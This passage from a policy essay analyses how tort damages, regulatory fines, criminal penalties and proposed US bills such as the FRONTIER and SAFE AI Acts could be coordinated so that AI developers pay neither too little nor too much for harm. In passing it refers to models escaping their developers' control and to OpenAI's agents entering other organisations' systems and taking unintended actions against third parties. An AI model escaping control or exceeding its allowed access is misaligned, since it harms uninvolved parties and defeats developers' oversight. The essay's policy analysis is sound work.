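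Michigan went furthest, protecting drug makers from product liability suits from 1996 if the FDA had approved the drug and its label, unless the company had defrauded the agency or broken its labelling rules. This makes sense only if the FDA's standards set the most the law should require as well as the least, and Logue doubted that they do. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

Dean Ball proposes protecting AI developers from liability if private bodies certify them. To justify that protection, a certificate would have to show that a developer had taken every precaution worth taking, and nobody yet knows which precautions those are. For most activities, Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest reducing damages for firms that a regulator has cleared. Reducing AI developers' damages, rather than eliminating them, would at least leave developers some reason to do more than certification requires.

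Negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety rule is negligence in itself, works in the other direction. The rule must have been meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. This saves the cost of proving carelessness from scratch, and it enlists victims to enforce rules that a regulator has no budget to enforce. (In California, the firm can still try to show that its breach was reasonable.)

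Negligence per se also requires that the breach contributed to the harm, which would limit its use against AI developers. Reporting an escape late does not cause that escape, though it might contribute to the next one. The doctrine fits better when a developer skips a test it promised in its SB 53 plan. But the standard of care then comes from the developer's own plan, so a company that promised a lot could be negligent for falling short while a rival that promised little would not be. Applying negligence per se to these plans would therefore give developers a reason to write vague ones.

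### Subtracting one sanction from another

Even if every authority applies the same standard, a developer can pay several times for breaking it. An offset, or credit, reduces one sanction by the amount the developer has already paid under another.

Suppose a developer does $100m of harm and has a 50% chance of being caught. Under the multiplier rule, it should pay $200m in total if caught. If victims have already won $100m, the regulator should add a fine of $100m. If the regulator ignores the damages and imposes a $200m fine, the developer pays $300m when caught, so its expected payment is $150m for $100m of harm.

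Logue applies the same logic to a tax on a risky activity. In his example, the activity has an expected harm of $100 and is taxed $20, so a court applying strict liability should award $80,000 instead of the full $100,000. American courts already do something similar when they deduct criminal restitution from tort damages.

The $200m total is correct only if the victims and the regulator succeed in the same cases. If each independently succeeds half the time, the developer pays $100m in the quarter of cases where only the victims win and $200m in the half where the regulator wins, or $125m on average. The regulator should instead bring the total up to $150m.

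The order of the cases matters more. Under the earlier assumption that both succeed or both fail, the table shows what the developer pays if caught and what it expects to pay.

| What happens | Damages | Fine | Total if caught | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims win first, and the regulator deducts the damages | $100m | $100m | $200m | $100m |
| Victims win first, and the regulator ignores the damages | $100m | $200m | $300m | $150m |
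| Regulator imposes the full fine, and victims win later | $100m | $200m | $300m | $150m |
| Regulator leaves room for damages, and victims win later | $100m | $100m | $200m | $100m |
| Regulator leaves room for damages, but nobody sues | None | $100m | $100m | $50m |

Regulators often finish before the courts do, so they have to guess whether anyone will sue. In the last row, the regulator wrongly assumes that someone will, and the developer expects to pay only $50m. In the running example, that leads it to install basic safeguards instead of strong ones. This is a real danger when AI agents cause harm, since none of the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered has yet claimed compensation.

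A court could not easily solve the problem in the third row by deducting the fine from the damages, because the victims would then go uncompensated while the government kept the money. The deduction is easier to defend if the fine goes to the victims, as SEC penalties sometimes do under the Fair Funds rule.

A conditional fine is one way to keep fines and damages from duplicating each other. For example, a regulator could fine a developer $200m and refund whatever it later paid to victims, up to $100m. The developer would then pay $200m in total whether or not anyone sued, unless damages exceeded $100m. The government would have to hold the money for years, and a legislature would probably have to authorise the refund.

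Delay also makes damages cheaper for the developer. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, $100m paid in five years costs it about $68m today. In the fourth row, the expected total would fall from $100m to $84m unless the court added interest. A start-up might have no money left when the damages are due.

Offsets can also encourage states to settle before they have investigated fully. Suppose several states each deduct what the others have collected, so that the total never exceeds $200m. The first state to settle can take most of the money, so each has a reason to hurry, even if it learns less about what went wrong. The developer pays $200m in any case, but it can choose to settle first with the state that demands the weakest safety conditions. The states could avoid this by agreeing on their shares in advance.

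### The Justice Department's policy on duplicate penalties

Federal prosecutors have had a written policy on offsetting penalties since May 2018. In *DOJ Calls Foul On Duplicative Corporate Penalties*, Quiñones says the Justice Department's Fraud Section, where he had worked, proposed a similar policy based on its own practice. He says many companies consider the risk that authorities will "pile on" when they decide whether to report their own misconduct. An AI developer would face the same problem if it reported an escape to one enforcer and four more then contacted it.

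The Department of Justice's current policy, *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, is firmest about coordination within the department. When several of its offices investigate one company for the same misconduct, their lawyers "should coordinate with one another" to avoid unnecessary duplication and should consider what the company is paying to the other offices. The department "should also endeavor, as appropriate," to coordinate with other federal agencies, states or foreign governments and take into account the penalties paid to them. Prosecutors can weigh how serious the misconduct was and how well the company cooperated, so a company that behaved badly may still pay twice. The policy does not stop them from also seeking restitution for victims.

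In June 2025 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division told its prosecutors when to credit a company for penalties it pays to other authorities. Under *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025), they should first consider where the money goes. Federal criminal fines go into a fund that supports crime victims. If a state's penalty goes into its general treasury, prosecutors should generally not reduce the federal fine to reflect it. The company must also ask for coordination early and must typically pay the other authority within a year of the federal settlement.

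Paul Weiss' *DOJ Issues New Guidance on Crediting Penalties in Coordinated Resolutions* warns that the 2025 guidance may lead prosecutors to give credit less often. Suppose prosecutors think $100m is the right total and a state has already collected $60m for its treasury. Under the 2018 policy, they could have reduced the federal fine to $40m, but under the 2025 guidance they would generally impose the full $100m, for a total of $160m. The guidance may well help victims, but a dollar paid to a state treasury deters a company as much as a dollar paid to a victims' fund.

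The department has since reorganised its corporate enforcement. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that the policy adopted in March supersedes individual offices' corporate enforcement policies, though it is unclear whether these include the 2025 guidance on credit. The department also has a new fraud division, whose prosecutors should follow the department's broader policies on corporate cases, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. In Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*, lawyers at Gibson Dunn warn that the division's work overlaps with that of other prosecutors and could lead to parallel investigations inside the department.

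The biggest limitation for AI developers is that the policy binds only federal lawyers. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can ignore it, and companies cannot enforce it in court. Eleven states are suing OpenAI and no federal prosecutor has charged the company, so the policy currently has nothing to coordinate.

### When states follow one another

*Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman, 2020) distinguishes two practices that companies complain about. Enforcers piggyback when they copy or join a case that someone else has paid to investigate. They pile on when each insists on its own penalty and the total is out of proportion to the misconduct.

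Her main example is Deutsche Bank, whose traders helped manipulate Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. In 2015 the bank agreed to pay about $2.5bn to the Justice Department, the federal futures regulator, and the financial regulators of New York and Britain. It paid another $220m in 2017 to settle with 45 states and $240m in 2018 to settle a private class action.

The later payments came to only about 15% of the total, and most of that money was for organisations that had lost out when the rate moved and that the 2015 penalties had not compensated. The payments are therefore less like piling on than they look. Judging whether Deutsche Bank paid too much would mean comparing the whole $3bn with the harm and the chance that the manipulation would have stayed hidden. Dishman also accepts that repeated cases may be necessary to deter fraud or compensate victims.

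Piggybacking also gives enforcers less reason to investigate, because others will share the proceeds. Suppose an investigation would cost $10m and lead to a settlement worth $3m to each of ten states. The settlement is worth $30m in total, but no state would pay $10m to get $3m, so each waits for another to begin. Reimbursing the lead state's costs from the settlement before dividing the rest would solve this.

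States often bring multistate actions, which can end in one settlement that covers all of them and lets the company negotiate a single total. But Dishman warns that they can also intensify piling on. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed separately, so a settlement with one would not bind the other seven.

A settlement can block part of a later case. California sued under its Unfair Competition Law over a test sold to predict a baby's sex, after customers had already settled a class action against the seller. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit let the state pursue civil penalties but not restitution for customers the settlement covered. If the children suing OpenAI over their data won a nationwide settlement, California could probably still seek penalties over the same data, but not restitution for those children.

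### Letting punitive damages run at the same time

Punitive damages are harder to coordinate because different juries may each try to punish all of a company's conduct. *Overlapping Remedies* (Huang, 2022) explains that class actions and the federal procedure for gathering related cases do not generally prevent this. It reviews proposals to use "concurrent remedies" instead. These resemble prison sentences served at the same time.

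Suppose three juries award punitive damages of $60m, $100m and $80m against a developer for the same reckless release. The awards total $240m, but if they ran concurrently, the developer would pay only the largest, $100m. It would still owe each plaintiff full compensation.

The courts would then have to divide the $100m. If they paid plaintiffs in the order of their verdicts, the first would receive $60m, the second $40m and the third nothing. Plaintiffs would race to trial, and the last might have little reason to ask for punitive damages. Dividing the money in proportion to the awards would be fairer, but no one could receive their full share until the last case ended.

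Judges would also need to know what each jury was punishing. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, but it may consider that harm in deciding how blameworthy the conduct was. Jurors may struggle to separate these two uses of the evidence. When a court ties punitive damages to the plaintiff's own loss, as the Supreme Court did with its 1:1 ratio in the *Exxon Valdez* case, there is much less duplication to remove.

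The same approach could help with injunctions and per-violation penalties. A judge could accept a developer's compliance with another court's containment order instead of issuing a slightly different one. If OpenAI made one false statement to a million Californians, a judge could recognise a million violations but impose a single penalty. California judges can already set penalties far below the maximum, so they could reach a similar result without a new doctrine.

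### Double jeopardy in the United States and Europe

The US Constitution's ban on double jeopardy, or trying someone twice for the same offence, does little to prevent overlapping sanctions on companies. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), bankers who had accepted civil penalties from a regulator argued that prosecutors could not then charge them over the same loans. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban covers only criminal punishment and the penalties were civil.

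Even two criminal cases over the same conduct can go ahead if different governments bring them. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), Alabama had convicted a man of illegally possessing a gun, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun. The Supreme Court upheld the second conviction because a state and the federal government are separate sovereigns, each with its own laws to enforce. Florida and the federal government could therefore both prosecute OpenAI over one shooting. The Justice Department has a policy against most repeat prosecutions of this kind, but that policy, like its policy on penalties, does not bind the states.

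The EU gives companies more protection. Article 50 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second trial or punishment for an offence after a final decision. EU judges look at whether the facts are the same and ignore the label that national law puts on a penalty. An administrative fine counts as criminal if it is meant to punish and is severe enough. However, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allows exceptions, which it worked out in three cases:

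- In *Menci* (2018), Italy's tax authority had fined a trader for not paying value-added tax, and prosecutors then charged him over the same debt. The Court said a country may allow both if the proceedings have complementary aims, the rules are clear, and the total punishment is no greater than necessary. It thought the Italian system could qualify, partly because the authorities could not collect the administrative fine after a criminal conviction.
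- In *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator fined the national postal company €2.3m over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4m. A court had already annulled the first fine. The Court of Justice said two authorities may punish the same facts if companies can foresee it, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total fits the seriousness of the offence.
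- In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), Italy fined Volkswagen €5m in 2016 for misleading customers about diesel emissions. German prosecutors fined it €1bn in 2018, and it did not appeal. Volkswagen was still challenging the Italian fine. The Court held that the German decision, which had become final first, could block the Italian one if the facts were identical, since the two countries had not coordinated.

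Under the Volkswagen ruling, a company facing several fines can accept one quickly and use it to contest the others. Volkswagen accepted the largest, but an AI developer might accept the smallest to try to avoid the rest.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act also requires authorities to consider each other's fines, including those under other laws for the same activity, before they set their own. This could matter a lot for a developer that used personal data to manipulate people. With €20bn in turnover, it could be fined up to €1.4bn under the AI Act and another €800m under the EU's data-protection law.

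A national authority setting a fine under the EU AI Act must consider earlier fines but need not subtract them. Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, does not list earlier fines as a factor, though the Commission must still respect proportionality and the Charter. The Charter's protection against double punishment does not cover compensation or penalties imposed outside the EU. A developer could therefore have to pay California, the Commission and injured Europeans for the same failure, without any court having to consider the total.

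### What each tool fixes, and who has to agree

| Tool | What it fixes | What it costs | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Conflicting state standards | Victims may lose their claims, even if the federal standard is weak | Congress; courts interpret the clause |
| Compliance defence | Uncertainty about what counts as careful | Less reason to do more than the rule requires | Each state's legislature, or Congress |
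| Negligence per se | Rules that regulators rarely enforce | Liability for breaking poor rules; vaguer safety plans | Courts, which already use it |
| Offset | Several payments for one harm | Depends on the order of cases, and can set off a race to settle | Whichever authority acts later, unless a statute requires it |
| Conditional fine | Not knowing whether victims will sue | The government has to hold money for years | Usually a legislature |
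| Justice Department policy | Duplicate federal penalties | Gives companies no right to a reduction | The department alone |
| Multistate settlement | Separate state penalties | Some states profit from others' work | Every participating state, and the company |
| Concurrent punitive damages | Several juries punishing the same conduct | Later plaintiffs may receive less | Courts or legislatures in each state |
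| US double-jeopardy rule | A second prosecution by the same government | Does not cover civil penalties or other governments | Nobody; it already applies |
| EU double-jeopardy rule | Repeated punishment for the same facts | An early, small fine might block a larger one | Nobody; but authorities must coordinate if they want to punish twice |
| Article 99 of the EU AI Act | Several administrative fines for one act | Authorities need not subtract anything | Nobody; it already applies |

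## How should liability for AI harm be coordinated?

Coordination should raise what developers expect to pay for harming strangers, and lower it where several authorities charge for the same harm. The models and the enforcement records support six principles:

1. Decide what a developer should pay in total, then divide that sum among the regimes.
2. Where the harm would exceed a developer's assets, penalise missing precautions before any harm happens.
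3. Credit payments for the same harm against one another.
4. Treat safety rules as a minimum unless they are both complete and enforced.
5. Reserve criminal sanctions for knowing conduct and concealment.
6. Make rewards for early reporting bind every enforcer.

### The case for each principle

Each authority controls only its own penalty, but a developer responds to the total, so someone has to set the total. A legislature could set it as a multiple of the harm, such as one times the harm for failures that everybody notices and twice the harm for intrusions that the authorities trace half the time. The multiple can be lower where the victims are customers, because the prospect of losing business already deters the developer.

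Multiplying damages does not work for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, so the law has to penalise the missing precaution instead. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200bn disaster, a guaranteed penalty for skipping comprehensive measures has to exceed $145m. If inspectors catch only half of the developers that skip them, the penalty has to exceed $290m, which a company with $5bn could pay. This is the hardest principle to apply, because a regulator has to know which safeguards frontier models need.

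One payment should be credited against another only when both are for the same harm. If OpenAI pays Iowa for misleading Iowans, that should not reduce what it owes Hugging Face. Penalties for hiding evidence or defying an order should not count towards the total. If they did, a developer that already expected to pay the full $200m could hide evidence at no extra cost. Where a fine and damages cover the same harm, the fine should be reduced, since the victims need the money more than a state treasury does.

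Logue's reasoning implies that a safety rule should protect a developer from lawsuits only if the rule requires every precaution worth taking and the regulator catches those who break it. No AI statute in force in the United States meets that test yet.

Criminal law suits lies and defiance because a careful person can misjudge a test but need never lie about one or defy an order.

A reward for reporting needs to bind all the public enforcers but not the victims. In the earlier example with five enforcers, monitoring and reporting were worthwhile only if four of them waived their claims. Those four could be the prosecutor and the three attorneys general, so the victims would keep all their claims.

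### The running example under three schemes

The table uses the earlier example of a model that could cause $100m of harm, for which strong safeguards are best. Victims win $100m half the time. The table compares three schemes for two developers, a large one that can pay any sum and a start-up with only $45m.

Under tort alone, the developer pays only damages. Under uncoordinated stacking, two states each add a $200m fine in the cases that victims win, to make up for developers escaping liability half the time. Under the coordinated scheme, a single fine brings the total to $200m in those cases, so the fine is $100m once the victims have collected damages. A separate $12m penalty applies to any developer without strong safeguards, whether or not harm occurs. Inspectors check one developer in four, so the penalty adds $3m to the expected cost of going without strong safeguards.

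| | Tort alone | Uncoordinated stacking | Coordinated scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed for the harm when caught | $100m | $500m | $200m |
| Large developer's safeguards | Basic | Strong | Strong |
| Large developer's cost per launch | $4.5m | $9m | $6m |
| Society's cost per launch | $7m | $6m | $6m |
| Start-up's safeguards | None | None | Strong |
| Start-up's cost per launch | $2.25m | $2.25m | $4.45m |
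| Society's cost per launch | $10m | $10m | $6m |

Stacking leads the large developer to adopt the right safeguards, but also to drop launches worth between $6m and $9m. The start-up loses the same $45m whether it owes $100m or $500m, so only the penalty for missing safeguards changes its decision. Adding that penalty to the uncoordinated scheme would work just as well for the start-up, so the benefit of coordinating the fines comes only from the large developer's extra launches.

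Under the coordinated scheme, the start-up's expected cost per launch is still $1.55m less than society's, so it will launch some products that it should not. Compulsory insurance for the full $200m would close the gap, because the start-up would pay a premium of about $2m, plus the insurer's costs, instead of the $0.45m it expects to pay for harm.

The example assumes that the regulator wins in the same cases as the victims. If each instead wins half the time, independently of the other, the expected total, T, rises from $100m to $125m. The large developer still keeps strong safeguards, and its launches cost $6.5m instead of $6m, a small increase compared with the $9m under stacking.

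### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo annual audits and report incidents to the Commerce Department. The largest of them would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

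The Justice Department could seek up to $1m for each violation, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. Each day would count as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365m. That penalty is large enough to matter in the $200bn example if the authorities caught at least 40% of the developers that skipped comprehensive measures.

But the penalties mostly cover procedures. A developer that hired a verifier, received a damning report and filed its response on time would owe no penalty for its inadequate precautions unless it had also broken its own framework.

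The bill's safety benchmark is weak too. Precautions are acceptable under it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $30bn to the public and has a 1% chance of causing $1tn of harm, which is an expected harm of $10bn. The model would pass even if another $100m of safeguards would halve the risk. The benchmark is therefore a minimum at best, and courts should stay free to require more precautions.

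The July text would preserve state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, which should include negligence, product liability and the consumer-protection statutes that states are using against OpenAI. It would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute as the laws targeted. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, defended displacing these laws as a way to get uniform standards instead of fifty different sets.

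The bill bars states from suing over a violation while a federal suit over the same violation is pending, and it pauses state suits already under way. No clause credits one payment against another. The bill does not specify whether ten states could each collect the maximum for one late report if the Justice Department did not sue, or whether a state could sue after the federal case ended.

The July text's reporting rules break the sixth principle. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt, so developers would have to report many more failures than under SB 53, and do so within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then share the reports with every attorney general who had signed up. The attorneys general would not have to offer leniency and could use the reports in consumer-protection suits. In the example with five enforcers, this combination made monitoring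 least worthwhile.

The criminal provisions fit the principles better. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order would cost up to $10m per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. The prison term matters because a company like OpenAI, which takes in roughly $137m a day, might be able to afford $10m a day. Lying in the required reports could already be a crime, since they go to a federal agency.

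### The other proposals

Later proposals have moved away from preemption. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have displaced some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two newer bills and finds that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

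| Proposal | Main powers over developers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Daily penalties; emergency orders to stop a model | Displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Private verification; power to block models | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Civil penalties; government testing; power to block models; liability to third parties | Stronger state laws survive |
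| MONITOR Act | Approval needed before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care; power to block models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state AI laws |

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A fuller draft followed in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

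That liability would fill the largest gap in current law, because strangers such as Hugging Face are the victims least likely to collect damages. But it would apply alongside federal penalties, stronger state laws and ordinary tort claims, and neither the sponsors' press release nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions crediting payments under one against another. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

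Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, unlike SB 53, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Courts or legislators would then have to decide whether approval should reduce damages. By Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning, approval could justify a reduction, but it could justify full immunity only in rare cases.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. The draft's effect on tort would depend on whether "state AI laws" covered a negligence suit about a chatbot. An earlier Senate draft, from March, also imposed a duty of care but expressly allowed stronger state protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

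Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day in October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic risks. Easier lawsuits would help most where tort liability is too low, and they would do more good if fines fell as damages rose.

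According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

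Anthropic called these sensible policies that it had advocated since June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. The draft would override some state laws without setting a complete federal standard to replace them, so it conflicts with the principle that rules should be a minimum.

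At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The bill allows both class actions and civil penalties sought by attorneys general, and it leaves every existing claim in place. A state would be right to worry about harm to strangers, but adopting this bill would create the uncoordinated system shown in the table above.

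None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

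### Nobody can calculate the total in advance

Harm is hard to value, and economists still disagree about what the *Exxon Valdez* spill cost. The probability that those responsible for harm will be held liable is even harder to estimate, because nobody can count the cases in which they escape undetected.

Only the multiple has to be fixed beforehand, though, because by the time the last authority acts, the harm has happened and the victims may have collected compensation. Even a rough multiple would be a large improvement on none. If the authorities in the running example set T too high, at $130m, the large developer's launches would cost $6.6m, and it would drop those worth between $6m and $6.6m. Under stacking, it drops those worth between $6m and $9m. If projects are spread evenly by value, the rough multiple causes a twenty-fifth of the loss that stacking does.

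Setting the total too low is a greater danger, because a developer may then cut its safeguards. With the separate penalty for missing safeguards, the large developer in the example keeps strong safeguards even if T falls to about $13m.

This reply does not work for catastrophes. Estimates of the harm or its probability could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the developer could not pay for all the harm anyway. The law therefore has to rely almost entirely on penalties for failing to take precautions, which depend on a regulator's judgement.

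### Industry could capture a single enforcer

Companies would find it easier to influence one agency than fifty attorneys general and several thousand judges. A single agency's enforcement can also drop without any lobbying, as when the Securities and Exchange Commission's caseload against public companies fell sharply after a change of president.

Under the six principles, many authorities can investigate and sue, as Clopton recommends, as long as each one subtracts what others have already collected for the same harm. The multiple, however, needs a single decision. Industry would certainly lobby over it, but putting it in a statute would at least make the lobbying easier to see.

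The July FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to this problem. If the Justice Department sued a favoured company and then neglected the case, every state suit over the same violation would have to wait. Under the Clean Water Act, a government suit blocks a citizen suit only if the government is prosecuting diligently. Adding the same condition to the FRONTIER Act would let states proceed when the federal case was a sham.

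### Offsets take judgement away from the states

If California settles with a developer for a small sum and Iowa has to subtract the whole settlement from its own penalty, California has in effect decided what Iowans' injuries are worth. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a related complaint from critics of the June draft, who said it would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling.

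Iowa could still decide for itself how serious the harm was if it subtracted only what the developer had paid for harm to Iowans. Suppose a model does $100m of harm, spread evenly over ten states, and the developer pays half the time. Each state should then charge $20m, for a total of $200m. If Iowa considers its residents' injuries twice as serious as the other states would, it can charge $40m, and the total rises to $220m. If all ten states charged for the whole country's harm, the total would be $2bn. Most of the excess comes from states charging for harm to each other's residents, so states can disagree quite a lot about seriousness without causing much over-deterrence.

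Harm to something shared, such as the security of the internet, is hard to divide by state, so the states would need to agree on shares or let the federal government claim for it. Some attorneys general will also want to punish a company because they think it deserves it, regardless of what it has paid elsewhere. An estimate of T gives them no reason to subtract those payments. Congress could require them to, but that would overrule their view of justice.

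### Shields in exchange for audits may buy only paperwork

Some bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed enough information, though disclosing how a model was evaluated does not make it safe. One example is the Senate's RISE Act, which VentureBeat describes as offering a safe harbour to developers that list their training data and evaluation methods.

Suppose a certificate cuts T from $100m to $30m for the large developer in the running example, and no other penalty applies. If the auditors check only documents, the developer's expected cost is $3m with no safeguards, $3.5m with basic ones and $4.6m with strong ones. It therefore installs none, although it would have installed strong ones without the certificate. If the auditors certify only developers with strong safeguards, it installs them. Even then, a launch costs it $1.4m less than it costs society, so it will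 launch too much.

This objection is largely right, at least until auditors can show that they know which safeguards work. The July FRONTIER Act avoids the worst version of the problem because it shields the licensed verifiers, not the developers. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, and that threat would have to replace the threat of a lawsuit. This might work if the Commerce Department were willing to revoke licences, but if there were only a few verifiers, revoking one's licence could leave the largest developers without a verifier.
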